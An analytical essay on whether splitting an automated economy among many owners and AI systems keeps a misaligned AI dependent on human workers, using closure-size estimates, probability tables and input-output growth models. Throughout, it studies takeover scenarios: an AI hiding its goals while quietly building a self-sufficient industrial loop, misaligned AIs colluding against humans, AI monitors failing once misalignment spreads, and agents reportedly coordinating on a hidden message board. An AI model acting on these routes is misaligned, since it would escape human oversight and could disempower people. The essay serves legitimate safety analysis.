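# Could One Self-Sufficient Firm, State or Enclave Free a Misaligned AI from Dependence on Humans?

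## How dividing an automated economy might keep an AI dependent, and when it would not

AI systems run on physical equipment, which depends on people to mine ores, operate power plants, make processors and replace broken parts. A misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject) therefore has a practical reason to leave those people alive and at work for as long as it needs what they produce.

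Automation gradually removes that reason. If robots and software take over the mines, plants and factories, a misaligned AI may eventually need no humans. One hope is that this will take longer if many owners share the automated economy and many different AI systems run it, because no single AI would then control everything it needs to keep running on its own. Whether this hope is sound depends heavily on how small a set of mines, power plants and factories can be and still reproduce itself.

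People also favour division for political reasons. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026), by a writer who works on AI safety, appeals to the checks and balances of American government and concludes that "no one entity should be in charge", including the AI. This argument concerns liberty, and it could be right even if division did nothing to keep an AI dependent on people.

### What a misaligned AI needs from people

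AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes in an undated post how AI depends on human workers. Data centres draw electricity from a grid, and people run its power plants and work in the factories that replace its many breakable parts. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, last about five to seven years. Only a few key firms, in different parts of the world, work at each step of making them, and much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI that killed everyone at once would lose those engineers and have a few years of working chips at best, and much less if the power failed first.

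AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out the missing skills afterwards. But the AI could not be confident of this without practising, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture or grid repair far more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its goals. It might instead persuade or coerce the people who have the skills, though they are numerous and spread across the world. A commenter on the post thought it overstated the obstacles because it made no effort to think like an AI trying to get round them. This criticism is fair. The post makes a good case that sudden extermination would be a reckless gamble given today's industry, but a weaker one about an AI that prepares for years. It also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares whether it survives. An AI without such goals would lack this reason for restraint, but also much of the motive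 for seizing the world's resources.

How strong is the restraint while it lasts? Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the relationship as a bargain over a fixed quantity of resources. Let θ stand for the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce with no human contribution: 0 means full dependence on people and 1 means full independence. Human cooperation is then worth 1 − θ of the AI's output, and an AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most that share of resources to keep it. Let x_h be the share people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI, and x̄ the share that keeps human labour and institutions running. A bargain that benefits both sides exists only if

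θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

An AI that could manage 70% of its output alone (θ = 0.7) would concede at most 30% of the resources. At θ = 1 it would concede nothing, because any resources left to people would be unavailable for its own goal. The condition does not include the AI's general capability, so at a given θ the same limit applies to a brilliant AI and a mediocre one. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise as AI improves, and defends this assumption but does not prove it.

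A second result in the same paper limits how much even complete dependence can help people. An AI with enough bargaining power pays its suppliers only what keeps them supplying, which may be less than they had before. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep its workers able to work, but much less reason to keep them rich or free, or to look after anyone whose work it does not need. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles did their work.

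### Running, replacing and growing

The far end of this process now has a fairly exact definition. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to replace the vague milestone of "artificial general intelligence". *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry, which could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Ability alone does not meet the definition. An AI that could run a power plant falls short if it has no robots there because people still do the work.

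Cotra's account of what such a population would have to do contains three thresholds that place very different demands on industry.

The lowest level of self-sufficiency is keeping existing machines running. Robots must repair power lines, cooling systems and buildings faster than these decay. A stock of chips, machines and spare parts makes this much easier, and an AI with a large stock could run for years without making any processors.

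Replacing worn-out chips is harder, because someone has to mine quartz of the right purity, turn it into silicon wafers and print circuits on them, using machines that also wear out and need replacing. If processors last six years, an AI population must replace about a sixth of its chips every year to keep the number constant. If its factories can make only a tenth, the number of working chips falls by about 7% of the original total in the first year, however well the robots maintain the rest.

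Growth requires output above that line. More efficient software could let the same hardware run more copies for a while, but Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which adding copies would require more factories and power. In the long run, the population would also have to replace materials that became scarce. Her definition includes growth, so a population that only maintained its numbers would not qualify, though it might already have little reason to spare humans.

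In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds a scale for measuring progress in any one sector of the economy. A sector reaches *adequacy* once it would still produce something with all its human workers gone, *parity* once losing its AI would slow it more than losing its humans, and *supremacy* once its output would rise if the humans left. Adequacy is a low bar, since a chip industry producing a twentieth of its former output would meet it but might still make far too few chips to replace those that wear out.

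From here on, *self-sufficient* means able to maintain, replace and multiply one's own chips, power supply and robots without goods or labour from outside. This is a stricter version of Cotra's idea. In her test, the people are gone but the AIs keep all the world's machinery. A self-sufficient firm or country must also do without everyone else's machinery. There could therefore be a period when the world's AI systems together pass her test but no single firm or country comes close to passing the stricter one. If division helps at all, it helps during that period.

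### The argument step by step

A *fragment* is a part of the economy that one owner, government or AI system controls, such as a firm, state, bloc or industrial enclave. A *closed loop* is a set of production processes that together make all their own inputs except raw materials and sunlight. The *closure size* is the smallest scale at which a closed loop can run with a given technology.

1. A misaligned AI that needs inputs from others has a reason not to destroy or disable those who supply them.
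2. Division spreads the inputs, so that an AI in charge of one fragment must obtain many of them from fragments it does not control.
3. The restraint on that AI ends once its own fragment contains a closed loop.
4. A fragment can contain a closed loop only if it is at least as large as the closure size.
5. Division therefore offers dependable protection only while the closure size is larger than the largest fragment that any one AI controls.

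Premise 2 obscures how automation changes whom an AI depends on. An AI that needs the other fragments needs people only while people work in them. Once those fragments are fully automated, it needs only their machines and the AIs that run them. People then stay safe only if those other AIs, or their owners, would cut off supplies to an AI that attacked humans. In a highly automated economy, the first premise is therefore a claim about the loyalty of the remaining AIs, and dividing the economy does not by itself make them loyal.

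Premise 3 sets its boundary a little too neatly. An AI with a large stock could break with its suppliers before its loop was complete if it expected to finish the loop before the stock ran out. If its chips would last five years and it needed three more years to build a working chip factory, it might take the risk. AI Impacts' point about untested skills applies here, since nobody has built such a factory alone before and the three-year estimate could easily be wrong.

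The comparison in premise 5 also changes over time, because closure size is an absolute quantity, such as a number of factories of each kind, whereas fragments are usually described as shares of the economy. Imagine an economy of 100 units split into ten equal fragments, each too small to meet a closure size of 25. If the economy grows to two and a half times its size and the closure size stays the same, every fragment reaches 25 without any mergers. That takes between thirteen and fourteen years at 7% annual growth, and three and a half years at 30%, a rate some people expect of an automated economy. Better robots or simpler machine designs would shorten these times by lowering the closure size. Growth need not lead to closure, because a fragment can also grow by making more of the one thing it already makes.

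### Ten fragments: an illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the closure size. Suppose an economy is divided into ten equal fragments, and each independently has a 5% chance of having a misaligned AI in charge.

If any fragment could stand alone, safety would require all ten AIs to be sound. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one fragment is both misaligned and self-sufficient is

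1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Suppose instead that a closed loop needs a quarter of the economy. Two fragments hold only a fifth, so at least three would have to be misaligned and cooperate. The chance that three or more of the ten are misaligned is about 1.2%. If one AI ran the undivided economy, the chance that a misaligned AI controlled a closed loop would be 5%. Division therefore cuts the danger to a quarter or less in this case, although it made the danger eight times as likely in the previous one.

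| Share of the economy a loop needs | Misaligned fragments required | Chance that at least so many are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1 | 40% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 2 | 8.6% |
| Over 20%, up to 30% | 3 | 1.2% |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | 4 | 0.1% |

In the second row, no fragment can survive alone, but the figure is still above the 5% for the undivided economy. Division brings it below 5% only if two misaligned AIs would fail to join forces about four times in ten or more.

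The percentages measure how often an AI stops depending on others, not how bad that would be. A misaligned AI would run all of the undivided economy but perhaps only a tenth of the divided one, where it would face nine other fragments mostly under trustworthy control. Someone could reasonably prefer a 40% chance of that to a 5% chance of a misaligned AI running everything.

### Copies of one model

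The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the fragments fail independently. Ten owners may well buy their AI from the same developer. If all ten fragments run copies of one model and a fault in its training makes it misaligned, all ten will be misaligned, and because the copies share the same goals, they would have little trouble agreeing on a plan. The chance of disaster is then 5%, the same as before the economy was divided.

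Dividing an economy among a few models can be riskier than leaving it to one. If the closure size is still a quarter of the economy and two models each run half, either model alone controls enough for a closed loop, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is 9.8%. With four models that each run a quarter, the chance rises to 18.5%. With five that each run a fifth, at least two must be misaligned to control enough, and the chance of that is only 2.3%. A proposal to divide an economy among "many" AIs should therefore be judged by how much industry each separately trained model runs, rather than by the number of owners.

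Different models can fail together too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. Developers who use similar methods and data may also build in similar faults. If half of each fragment's 5% risk of misalignment comes from a flaw that affects all ten fragments at once, and the other half remains independent, the chance of three or more misaligned fragments rises from 1.2% to about 2.7%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Making the fragments smaller would barely reduce that figure.

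### Unequal and specialised fragments

Real economies are divided unevenly. If one fragment has 30% of the economy and seven others have 10% each, and a closed loop still requires a quarter of the economy, the large fragment needs no partners. The chance of trouble is then 5.4%, slightly above the undivided case. Premise 5 refers to the largest fragment rather than the average because the small fragments do not offset the risk from one that is large enough.

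An equal division might not stay equal, either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that small differences in intelligence between AI systems would compound as the better ones acquired more computing power and improved themselves, perhaps until one dominated the rest. If so, someone would have to keep working to maintain the division. A footnote adds that a lasting balance among rival AIs would also be bad for people's influence and access to resources.

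Specialisation has the opposite effect. The calculation assumed that any three fragments would be enough, but three that grow food, write software and build houses cannot make a processor between them. If only one fragment makes a *critical import*, an input that may cost little but without which a loop stops, a group of misaligned AIs would need that fragment and at least two others, and the chance of that falls to about 0.4%. A fragment's size in money is therefore a poor guide to its self-sufficiency, and one with 40% of the economy may be further from a closed loop than a carefully assembled one with 15%.

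An economy can be divided in two ways. It can split into ten miniature copies of itself, each with its own mines, power plants and chip factories, or into ten fragments that each hold a single stage of production that all the others need. Miniature copies are the dangerous kind once the closure size is small, because each could close its loop. With ten indispensable stages, all ten AIs would have to be misaligned before they jointly held a closed loop, which is almost impossible if their failures are independent. But any one of them could stop the whole economy, and a misaligned AI at an indispensable stage could use that threat against people as easily as people could use it against an AI.

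In Mohseni's model, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, they undercut each other until each receives no more than it would have had without a deal. Only a supplier that nobody can undercut, or a group that acts as one, has any leverage over the AI. Ten competing chip makers therefore give people less leverage than one, unless the ten agree to act together. Having many interchangeable firms in each industry, which competition authorities usually like best, is close to the worst division for keeping an AI dependent.

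A supplier's hold over an AI is seldom absolute. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four factors it depends on besides market share: the cost of switching suppliers, the time customers need to approve a new one, their inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity. All of these affect timing. If a supplier cuts off an AI that has two years of spare parts, the cutoff works only if the AI can neither make the parts nor find another source before they run out.

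### Trade and collusion

An AI in one fragment can buy what it lacks instead of seizing it. As long as its misalignment stays hidden, the other fragments have strong commercial reasons to sell it machine tools, robots and chips, including the equipment it would need to become self-sufficient. The restraint in Premise 2 therefore applies only once there is open conflict, and a patient AI can spend the years before that buying what it needs. However, a closed loop requires a lot of physical plant, and a firm's suppliers can see it duplicating their factories at a loss. It is much less certain whether they would read this as a warning or as ordinary vertical integration.

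Collusion is the more direct threat. Two misaligned AIs may want different things and still both prefer a world in which people cannot switch them off. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes this argument against playing several AIs off against one another. If the AIs pool their fragments of the economy, whether they still depend on humans turns on the size of the coalition, and the division among owners no longer protects anyone.

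Such a coalition could be hard to form. An AI that proposes one cannot be sure that the other is misaligned, and an aligned AI would report the approach. The partners would also depend on each other instead of on people, and each would have to worry about what the other might do once people no longer mattered. These obstacles shrink if AIs can inspect each other's workings or make promises they cannot break, and they hardly exist between copies of one model. The cases observed so far are closer to coordination between copies than between rivals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during a cyberattack in 2026 and took their peers' participation as a reason to continue. This is evidence that agents from one developer can coordinate without being told to, but only weak evidence about AIs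 that different companies trained for different ends.

If AIs also do the policing, collusion can feed on itself. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which monitors find misaligned members and confiscate part of their resources. When the monitors come from that same population, detection weakens as misalignment spreads, and there is a tipping point at

z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀),

where x_a is the share of resources that sound AIs leave to people, q₀ is the chance of detection when all monitors are sound, and σ is the fraction of resources that a caught AI loses. If sound AIs leave people 20% and the expected penalty σq₀ is 50%, misaligned AIs die out while they make up less than 60% of the population and take over above that. With an expected penalty of 25%, the tipping point comes at only 20%. Applied to fragments, the model suggests that a divided economy can contain a few misaligned AIs quite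 well and then lose that ability rather suddenly. The model assumes that AIs which keep more resources spread faster, which seems plausible for competing firms and less so for states.

### Independence is not takeover

An AI that no longer needs people has lost one reason to leave them alone, but self-sufficiency alone does not give it the means to defeat them. In her later post, Cotra places self-sufficiency far from easy takeover. AIs that could barely keep themselves going would sit near adequacy in AI production, whereas she calls takeover trivial only at supremacy, when people would be worse than useless at any physical task and every country would rely on a fully automated military. A fragment of the economy that has only just become self-sufficient might be slow, poor and easy to bomb or blockade. Mohseni counts the ability to inflict such harm as a source of human leverage separate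 from the AI's dependence, though this leverage shrinks if people's power to do damage grows more slowly than the AI's output.

An AI could also take control before it becomes self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could seize the world and hold it while people still did essential physical work for them, under coercion or for pay. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and an AI that needed them would have to govern them somehow. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all real influence over the future. An AI's dependence on people is a strong obstacle to extinction, at least if the AI wants to survive. It is a much weaker obstacle to disempowerment, because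 an AI can need people's labour without giving them any say in how it uses the results.

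## Whether part of an economy can reproduce itself: the dispute and a calculation for the United States

Division protects people only while the closure size, meaning the smallest part of an economy that can reproduce itself, is larger than the largest fragment. Nobody has measured the closure size. Some people believe that modern industry needs nearly the whole world economy, while others believe that a much smaller set of mines and factories could keep itself going.

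### Hanson's argument from the division of labour

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001), gave a well-known reason to doubt that a small part of the economy could manage alone. Autarky means living without trade. Small tribes came close to it until a few centuries ago, but today a shop sells goods from distant factories, which buy parts from other distant factories, which buy materials from even further away. Hanson argues that specialisation is worth far more than all this transport costs, partly because specialists who work near one another improve faster. He thinks that people who write about the future underrate this interdependence, perhaps because human minds evolved in groups that made nearly everything they used.

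His examples include space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth and refrigerator-sized factories that can make anything, including copies of themselves. The most relevant here is a "local singularity", in which a small country or a large company makes a series of rapid advances and outgrows everyone else before they can respond. Hanson objects that this would require a powerful field of technology whose progress depends only on the field itself, and that the world had not yet seen one. Each new generation of smaller chips, for instance, is harder to design than the last, and the industry keeps advancing because an increasingly rich world can spend more on it. Isolated regions have usually grown more slowly than connected ones.

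Near the end of the essay, Hanson concedes that "high levels of autarky are not physically impossible". His claim is about what people will choose. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea than in space, and hardly anyone is interested in building one in either place.

A misaligned AI might choose differently. People who give up trade lose comforts they value, but an AI might care mainly about whether anyone can stop it, and might accept factories that produce half as much per machine in return for that security. It could also keep trading until it openly broke with humans, so until then it would lose money only on the plants it built as insurance, which is much less than it would lose by living without trade.

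Hanson's reasoning is stronger while people still own the fragment. Owners who want profits will ask why their firm is building a bearing factory when it could buy bearings for less, and an AI that keeps proposing such projects will have to explain itself. After an open break, the owners' objections no longer matter. The remaining argument is that self-sufficiency would be difficult, because the fragment would have to recreate skills that specialists elsewhere built up over decades. Hanson does not estimate how large a fragment could do this.

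One of his forecasts now looks wrong. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for a human in conversation, but large language models are single programs with very broad abilities. These models run on chips from one of the most finely divided supply chains in the world, so AI hardware has come to depend more on trade even as AI software has become less specialised.

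### Can an industrial core break away?

One common way to estimate AI's effect on growth treats the economy as a pipeline whose stages must all expand together. If machines can do a share X of the work and the rest still needs people, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X). Automating 90% of the economy would then multiply output by ten at best.

In January 2026, a manufacturing engineer objected to this picture in an online essay, arguing that an economy is a network of processes and that part of it can grow alone if it needs nothing from the parts that are not growing. For example, factory output can rise tenfold without ten times as many lawsuits. The engineer imagines a core of automated mines and factories that make the machines for more mines and factories. This core would need few doctors and little housing, and would buy from outside only what it could not make, such as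 semiconductors or rare earths. These purchases are a minor exception in an argument about growth, but they matter far more in one about dependence, because an AI runs on semiconductors.

A commenter replied that the network is too densely connected for any part to operate without the rest. Nearly every factory needs steel, concrete and copper wire, either directly or through its suppliers, usually within three steps. A self-contained industrial zone in the Australian outback would have to make almost all such staples at prices comparable to the rest of the world's, so it would need an economy at least as large as a big country's. An economy that size would contain most industries, and the pipeline formula would be a fair approximation inside it.

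The reply makes a good case that the core needs many kinds of plant, but it does not establish how big each plant must be. The step from needing many kinds of plant to needing large ones depends on the condition about prices, since a small steelworks can make steel but usually cannot make it cheaply. A firm has to meet that condition to survive in an open market, but an AI willing to pay heavily for independence does not.

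The engineer granted that the core would be very large but thought it would still be far smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. Designers can also reduce the number of things the core needs. Electric vehicle makers already replace some flexible wiring, which people still have to install by hand, with rigid stamped conductors that a machine can bolt together. Hydraulic joints could eliminate much of the weight of a robot's motors and power electronics.

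The engineer's case also depends on a disputed assumption, that AI could design industrial machinery and keep it running. The engineer blames most failed automation on ordinary incompetence: firms change a process without measuring whether the change helped, and small faults accumulate until something breaks. A closed loop would be especially vulnerable to such faults. If it had 1,000 processes that all had to work, and each independently worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work at once only 37% of the time. Large stocks of spare parts would help a lot, but the loop would have to make those too.

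### A two-good economy

Economists' standard tool for studying such networks is the input-output table, an official account of what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Damon Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

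Consider an economy that makes only steel and electricity, with robots in place of workers. For simplicity, let the robots cost nothing. In one year, the economy produces 30 units of steel and 10 of electricity.

| Product | Used by steel mills | Used by power stations | Left over | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 3 | 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Electricity | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The 4 units of steel that the two industries use go into repairs and replacement parts. The mills themselves contain 30 units of steel and the power stations contain 20, for a total of 50. If the robots turn the 26 spare units into more mills and power stations in the same proportions, capacity grows by 26/50, or 0.52, a year. New plant adds to output as soon as it opens, so the growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in about 16 months.

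This rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest at which an economy can grow in balance if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. Balance matters because an economy with twice as many power stations as its steel mills need would have spare electricity but could still grow no faster than its steel supply allowed.

The same bookkeeping works for any number of products:

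x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of all industries' outputs and g is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out plant, and B gives the plant it must have in place. In an economy where every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, only one value of g, the von Neumann growth rate, allows all the outputs to be positive.

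Now suppose every power station needs a control chip that burns out within a year and that the economy has to import. If the chips cost 1% of total output, which is 0.4 units of steel when a unit of electricity is worth as much as a unit of steel, growth falls from 52% to 51.2%, or to 50.4% if the foreign supplier doubles its price. The economy's closure (the share of its inputs, by value, that it can make) is about 99%.

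If the supplier stops selling, the power stations fail one by one as their chips burn out. The mills then have no electricity and stop, and no new plant is built. The economy stops growing and then shrinks, because idle mills still rust. A cost share indicates how much a price rise would hurt, but gives almost no information about what would happen if the goods did not arrive.

That depends on how long the stock would last and how good the alternative would be. The chip would be a convenience if local engineers could replace it with a mechanical controller that wasted a tenth of the electricity, but a critical import, however little it cost, if nothing else could do its job.

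### The calculation with American data

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, does the same calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays whose first part he revised in May 2026. He uses the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, which cover 398 industries in the form he needs. He takes data on each industry's buildings and equipment, and how fast they wear out, from other official sources. He adds roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry relies on them, and replaces human labour with two new industries that make robots and provide computing.

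Binder's central case uses a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost without a break, doing the work of about four full-time employees. Replacing workers, whether physical or office, also requires computing. A server with eight graphics processors costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and on his assumptions provides enough computing to replace about 130 people. That number depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

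The resulting growth rates per year depend heavily on how hard the plants run:

| How plants run | Free labour | Central costs | Costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with realistic stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At a rate of 0.56 the economy doubles in 1.2 years, and at 0.33 it takes 2.1. Allowing for more expensive mining and energy, and for the time it takes to put up buildings, lowers the central figure for round-the-clock running from 0.79 to 0.59. These rates assume that people consume nothing. In his shorter essay, Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

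In such an economy, machinery would make up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% in the US today. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots and data centres together would account for only about 2%, which is why their cost has a fairly modest effect on growth. The tenfold case does not cover all the uncertainty about computing. Binder, who posts online as djbinder, has acknowledged that growth could be much slower if computing were a thousand times more expensive than he assumes, though he expects that costs would soon fall.

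These growth rates bear on Hanson's argument because they indicate how inefficient an automated economy could be and still grow quickly. When Binder assumes that every mine, oil well and gas well needs twenty times as much equipment per unit of output, the growth rate under round-the-clock running drops from 0.79 to 0.17, but the economy still doubles in about four years. Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy over the preceding century at roughly fifteen years. An AI's economy could therefore lose a great deal of efficiency through isolation and still grow several times faster than the world economy did when Hanson wrote, although it would fall behind any automated rival that traded freely. This assumes that the isolated economy can make every input it needs, however inefficiently.

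### Solar power, and why energy is not the obstacle

Electricity from solar panels would slow this economy's growth considerably. At 2030 prices, with batteries that store four hours of output, the growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* falls from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, a doubling time of about a year and a half. With nuclear power, the rate is 0.50. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is much too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

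The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the slowdown through payback times. An industry's payback time is how long its plant takes to produce enough of its product to replace that plant, counting what its suppliers use. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by its longest payback time. Electricity generation pays back in about a month with today's fuels but takes 1.57 years with solar panels, which caps growth at 0.64 a year. Switching to solar power lowers growth from 1.15 to 0.48 a year. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier calculations because these calculations leave out offices and other things that exist only to serve human workers.

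Better panel designs could remove most of this limit. Today's panels last about 25 years, and much of their material is there to protect them from the weather. In an economy that doubled every few months, a panel that lasted only a year could still copy itself several times. Binder sketches a system of thin, short-lived panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines that would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Including the factories that make the parts and delays in the supply chain, he estimates that the system could double in ten days to a month. The design needs types of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and this doubling time applies only to the energy supply. He thinks production of robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer.

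This is fairly good news about power for an AI that wants independence. Solar panels come in small units, so even a small fragment of the economy could generate its own electricity if it could make panels, and panel designs could be simplified a lot. Computing has one of the shortest payback times in the same analysis, about ten days. But the payback time measures how fast an industry can expand when its suppliers are all operating, so it doesn't apply to a fragment without those suppliers.

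Old production methods could also speed up growth. American industry spent decades replacing workers with machines, so it now needs more equipment per unit of output. Where robots are cheap, a labour-intensive steel mill from 1947 may be a better choice than a modern one. Letting industries choose among methods from five years between 1947 and 2017, along with other savings, roughly doubles the growth rate, to between 1 and 2 a year. The calculation treats each year's economy as an island that can ship a limited range of goods to the others. Robots and computing have to come from the 2017 island because no earlier one could make them, so a fragment that went back to simpler steelmaking would still depend on a modern chip industry.

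### How long the change would take

The United States would need time to shift to the mix of industries that grows fastest. Binder models this shift with a simplified table of 71 industries and finds that electricity output would double in about four years and double again in another two. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment, while machinery and metals could double within months.

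Without construction delays, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years if plants run as they do now and in 2.4 years if they run round the clock. The four-year figure assumes round-the-clock running and realistic construction delays. Consumption stays at today's level in these versions. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

A simpler version of the model says more about fragments. Let investors put a fixed fraction f of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If k is the value of its capital per unit of yearly output, the sector matches the rest of the economy after

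T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

years. With g = 0.6 and k = 3, a country that invests 13% of its output (about what the United States spends on buildings and equipment) gets there in four and a half years. At 0.1% it takes twelve and a half. Binder's own figures are about five years and about twelve. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth delays the result by only seven or eight years, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own factories.

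At first sight, this is alarming for anyone who relies on division. A tenth of a percent of American output is about $30 billion a year, which several technology companies could each afford. If the formula held at that scale, a single firm could start an economy that would overtake the country's within about a dozen years.

Binder adds that a few tasks that machines cannot do would not prevent the boom. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers who had lost other jobs could do that task, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is the pipeline formula with X = 0.95. The argument is sound for growth, provided that the displaced workers can learn the work. But if the remaining twentieth included the upkeep of chip-making machines, a misaligned AI would still need people when the economy was twenty times larger, and it would need many more of them.

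The calculations also don't show whether any of this will happen. Vasco Grilo, introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, and Binder assumes full automation at the start without trying to predict when it will come. The same distinction between possibility and likelihood applies to fragments of an economy. An AI might be able to build an independent industry but never get the chance, because owners, regulators or competitors blocked it.

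### No smallest size

Dividing every number in the steel and electricity table by a thousand leaves the growth rate at 52%, so in the model a thousandth of a mill and a thousandth of a power station would grow as fast as whole ones. Models of this kind have no minimum size because they assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. The idea that $30 billion a year could start a complete economy comes from this assumption, and the American data provide no evidence for it.

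The international comparison in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates the problem. It gives growth rates for 18 rich countries, calculated from coarser tables of 45 industries and with labour assumed to be free. The rate is 0.64 for New Zealand, 0.59 for Slovakia, 0.50 for Japan and 0.39 for Germany. New Zealand imports its cars and advanced chips, yet its rate is well above those of Japan and Germany, two of the world's major machinery makers. This does not matter for Binder's purpose, which is to check that the recipes of American industry are not unusual. But the rates are not evidence that New Zealand could reproduce its own industrial base faster than Germany could, or at all.

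In practice, a minimum size exists because engineers cannot build some plants in small versions, and because modern industry uses so many different processes. Call the cost of the smallest workable plant for a given process m, and let w be the fraction of its capital that a well-balanced economy would devote to that process. The economy can keep the plant fully busy only if its total capital is at least m/w. To keep every plant busy, it must reach the largest of these ratios:

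S_full = max(m/w)

A fragment can be smaller than this if it lets some plants stand partly idle. It cannot be smaller than the combined cost of one plant of each kind:

S_min = sum of all m

Below S_min, the loop is missing at least one process. Just above it, the loop might run but grow very slowly, or fail to replace what wears out. Between the two sizes, an AI could accept inefficiency in exchange for independence, as Hanson's critics might suppose it would.

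Suppose, using invented figures, that the smallest useful factory for advanced chips costs $20 billion and that an economy would ideally put 5% of its capital into such factories. The economy would need $400 billion of capital to use the factory fully. A fragment with $100 billion could still build it, but that would take a fifth of its capital and leave less for everything else. Its growth rate would drop from 0.6 to about 0.5, which an AI might readily accept. But five plants costing $20 billion each would use up all its capital and leave nothing for mines or power stations.

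The number of processes can matter as much as the cost of the largest plant. If a closed loop needs 5,000 different processes and the smallest plant for each costs $20 million on average, the loop costs at least $100 billion, even if no single plant is especially expensive. Under the investment formula above, a sector that receives $30 billion a year has about $40 billion of capital after one year, or roughly $100 million for each of Binder's 398 industries, each of which covers many distinct products.

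These limits would matter less as the sector grew, and at a growth rate of 0.6 it would reach $400 billion in under four years. If the minimum size of plants were the only obstacle, it would delay closure for a few years, during which the sector would have to buy whatever it could not yet make. The obstacle is more serious when one factory normally supplies the entire world, because keeping that factory busy would take a large part of the world's capital. Some of that factory's suppliers may be just as hard to shrink.

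Smaller plants are sometimes possible. An engineer who had made a rougher estimate for a self-copying machine shop argued that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as equipment shrinks, and that machines a fifth of normal size could double in number in about five weeks. The exceptions included ovens and electric motors. Cheap robot labour would also make small plants less wasteful, since much of their disadvantage today is that they need more workers per unit of output. Neither point helps much with processes that need extreme precision, because a smaller factory may need the same expensive machine as a big one.

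### Imports and the chip objection

Binder's tables do not test his claim that the automated sector needs no inputs from the rest of the economy. The calculation behind the growth rates treats the United States as a closed economy, with exports at zero throughout, but the purchases in the tables include imported goods. When an American factory buys a foreign component, the model in effect assigns it to the American industry with the most similar name and assumes that this industry could make more of it by its usual methods. A country that had never made the component would therefore look as self-sufficient as one that did make it.

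The transition model instead holds net exports at their present level, so existing trade continues and all additional production takes place at home. This is a sensible way to study growth because it does not assume that foreign suppliers will expand as fast as the United States. It also means that today's imports of chips and machines continue every year, and neither model includes a case in which they stop.

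A reader of the series suggested that cutting-edge semiconductors might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital every year. The reader doubted that this would rule out fairly fast growth but wanted a proper analysis. djbinder replied that growing today's industry is different from growing an industry already arranged to grow fast. In the second case, he could not see how chips would limit growth, because they are a small share of physical capital even on pessimistic assumptions and a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. He added that he had not looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a broader industry in his data.

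Binder has separate purchase figures for each of the 398 industries, but the figures for equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broader groups, so the model gives each industry its group's average. A chip factory is therefore assumed to need as much equipment as electronics manufacturing in general, which includes a lot of ordinary assembly work. Chip making needs much more, so the model probably understates the investment needed for expansion. The 71-industry version is even less detailed.

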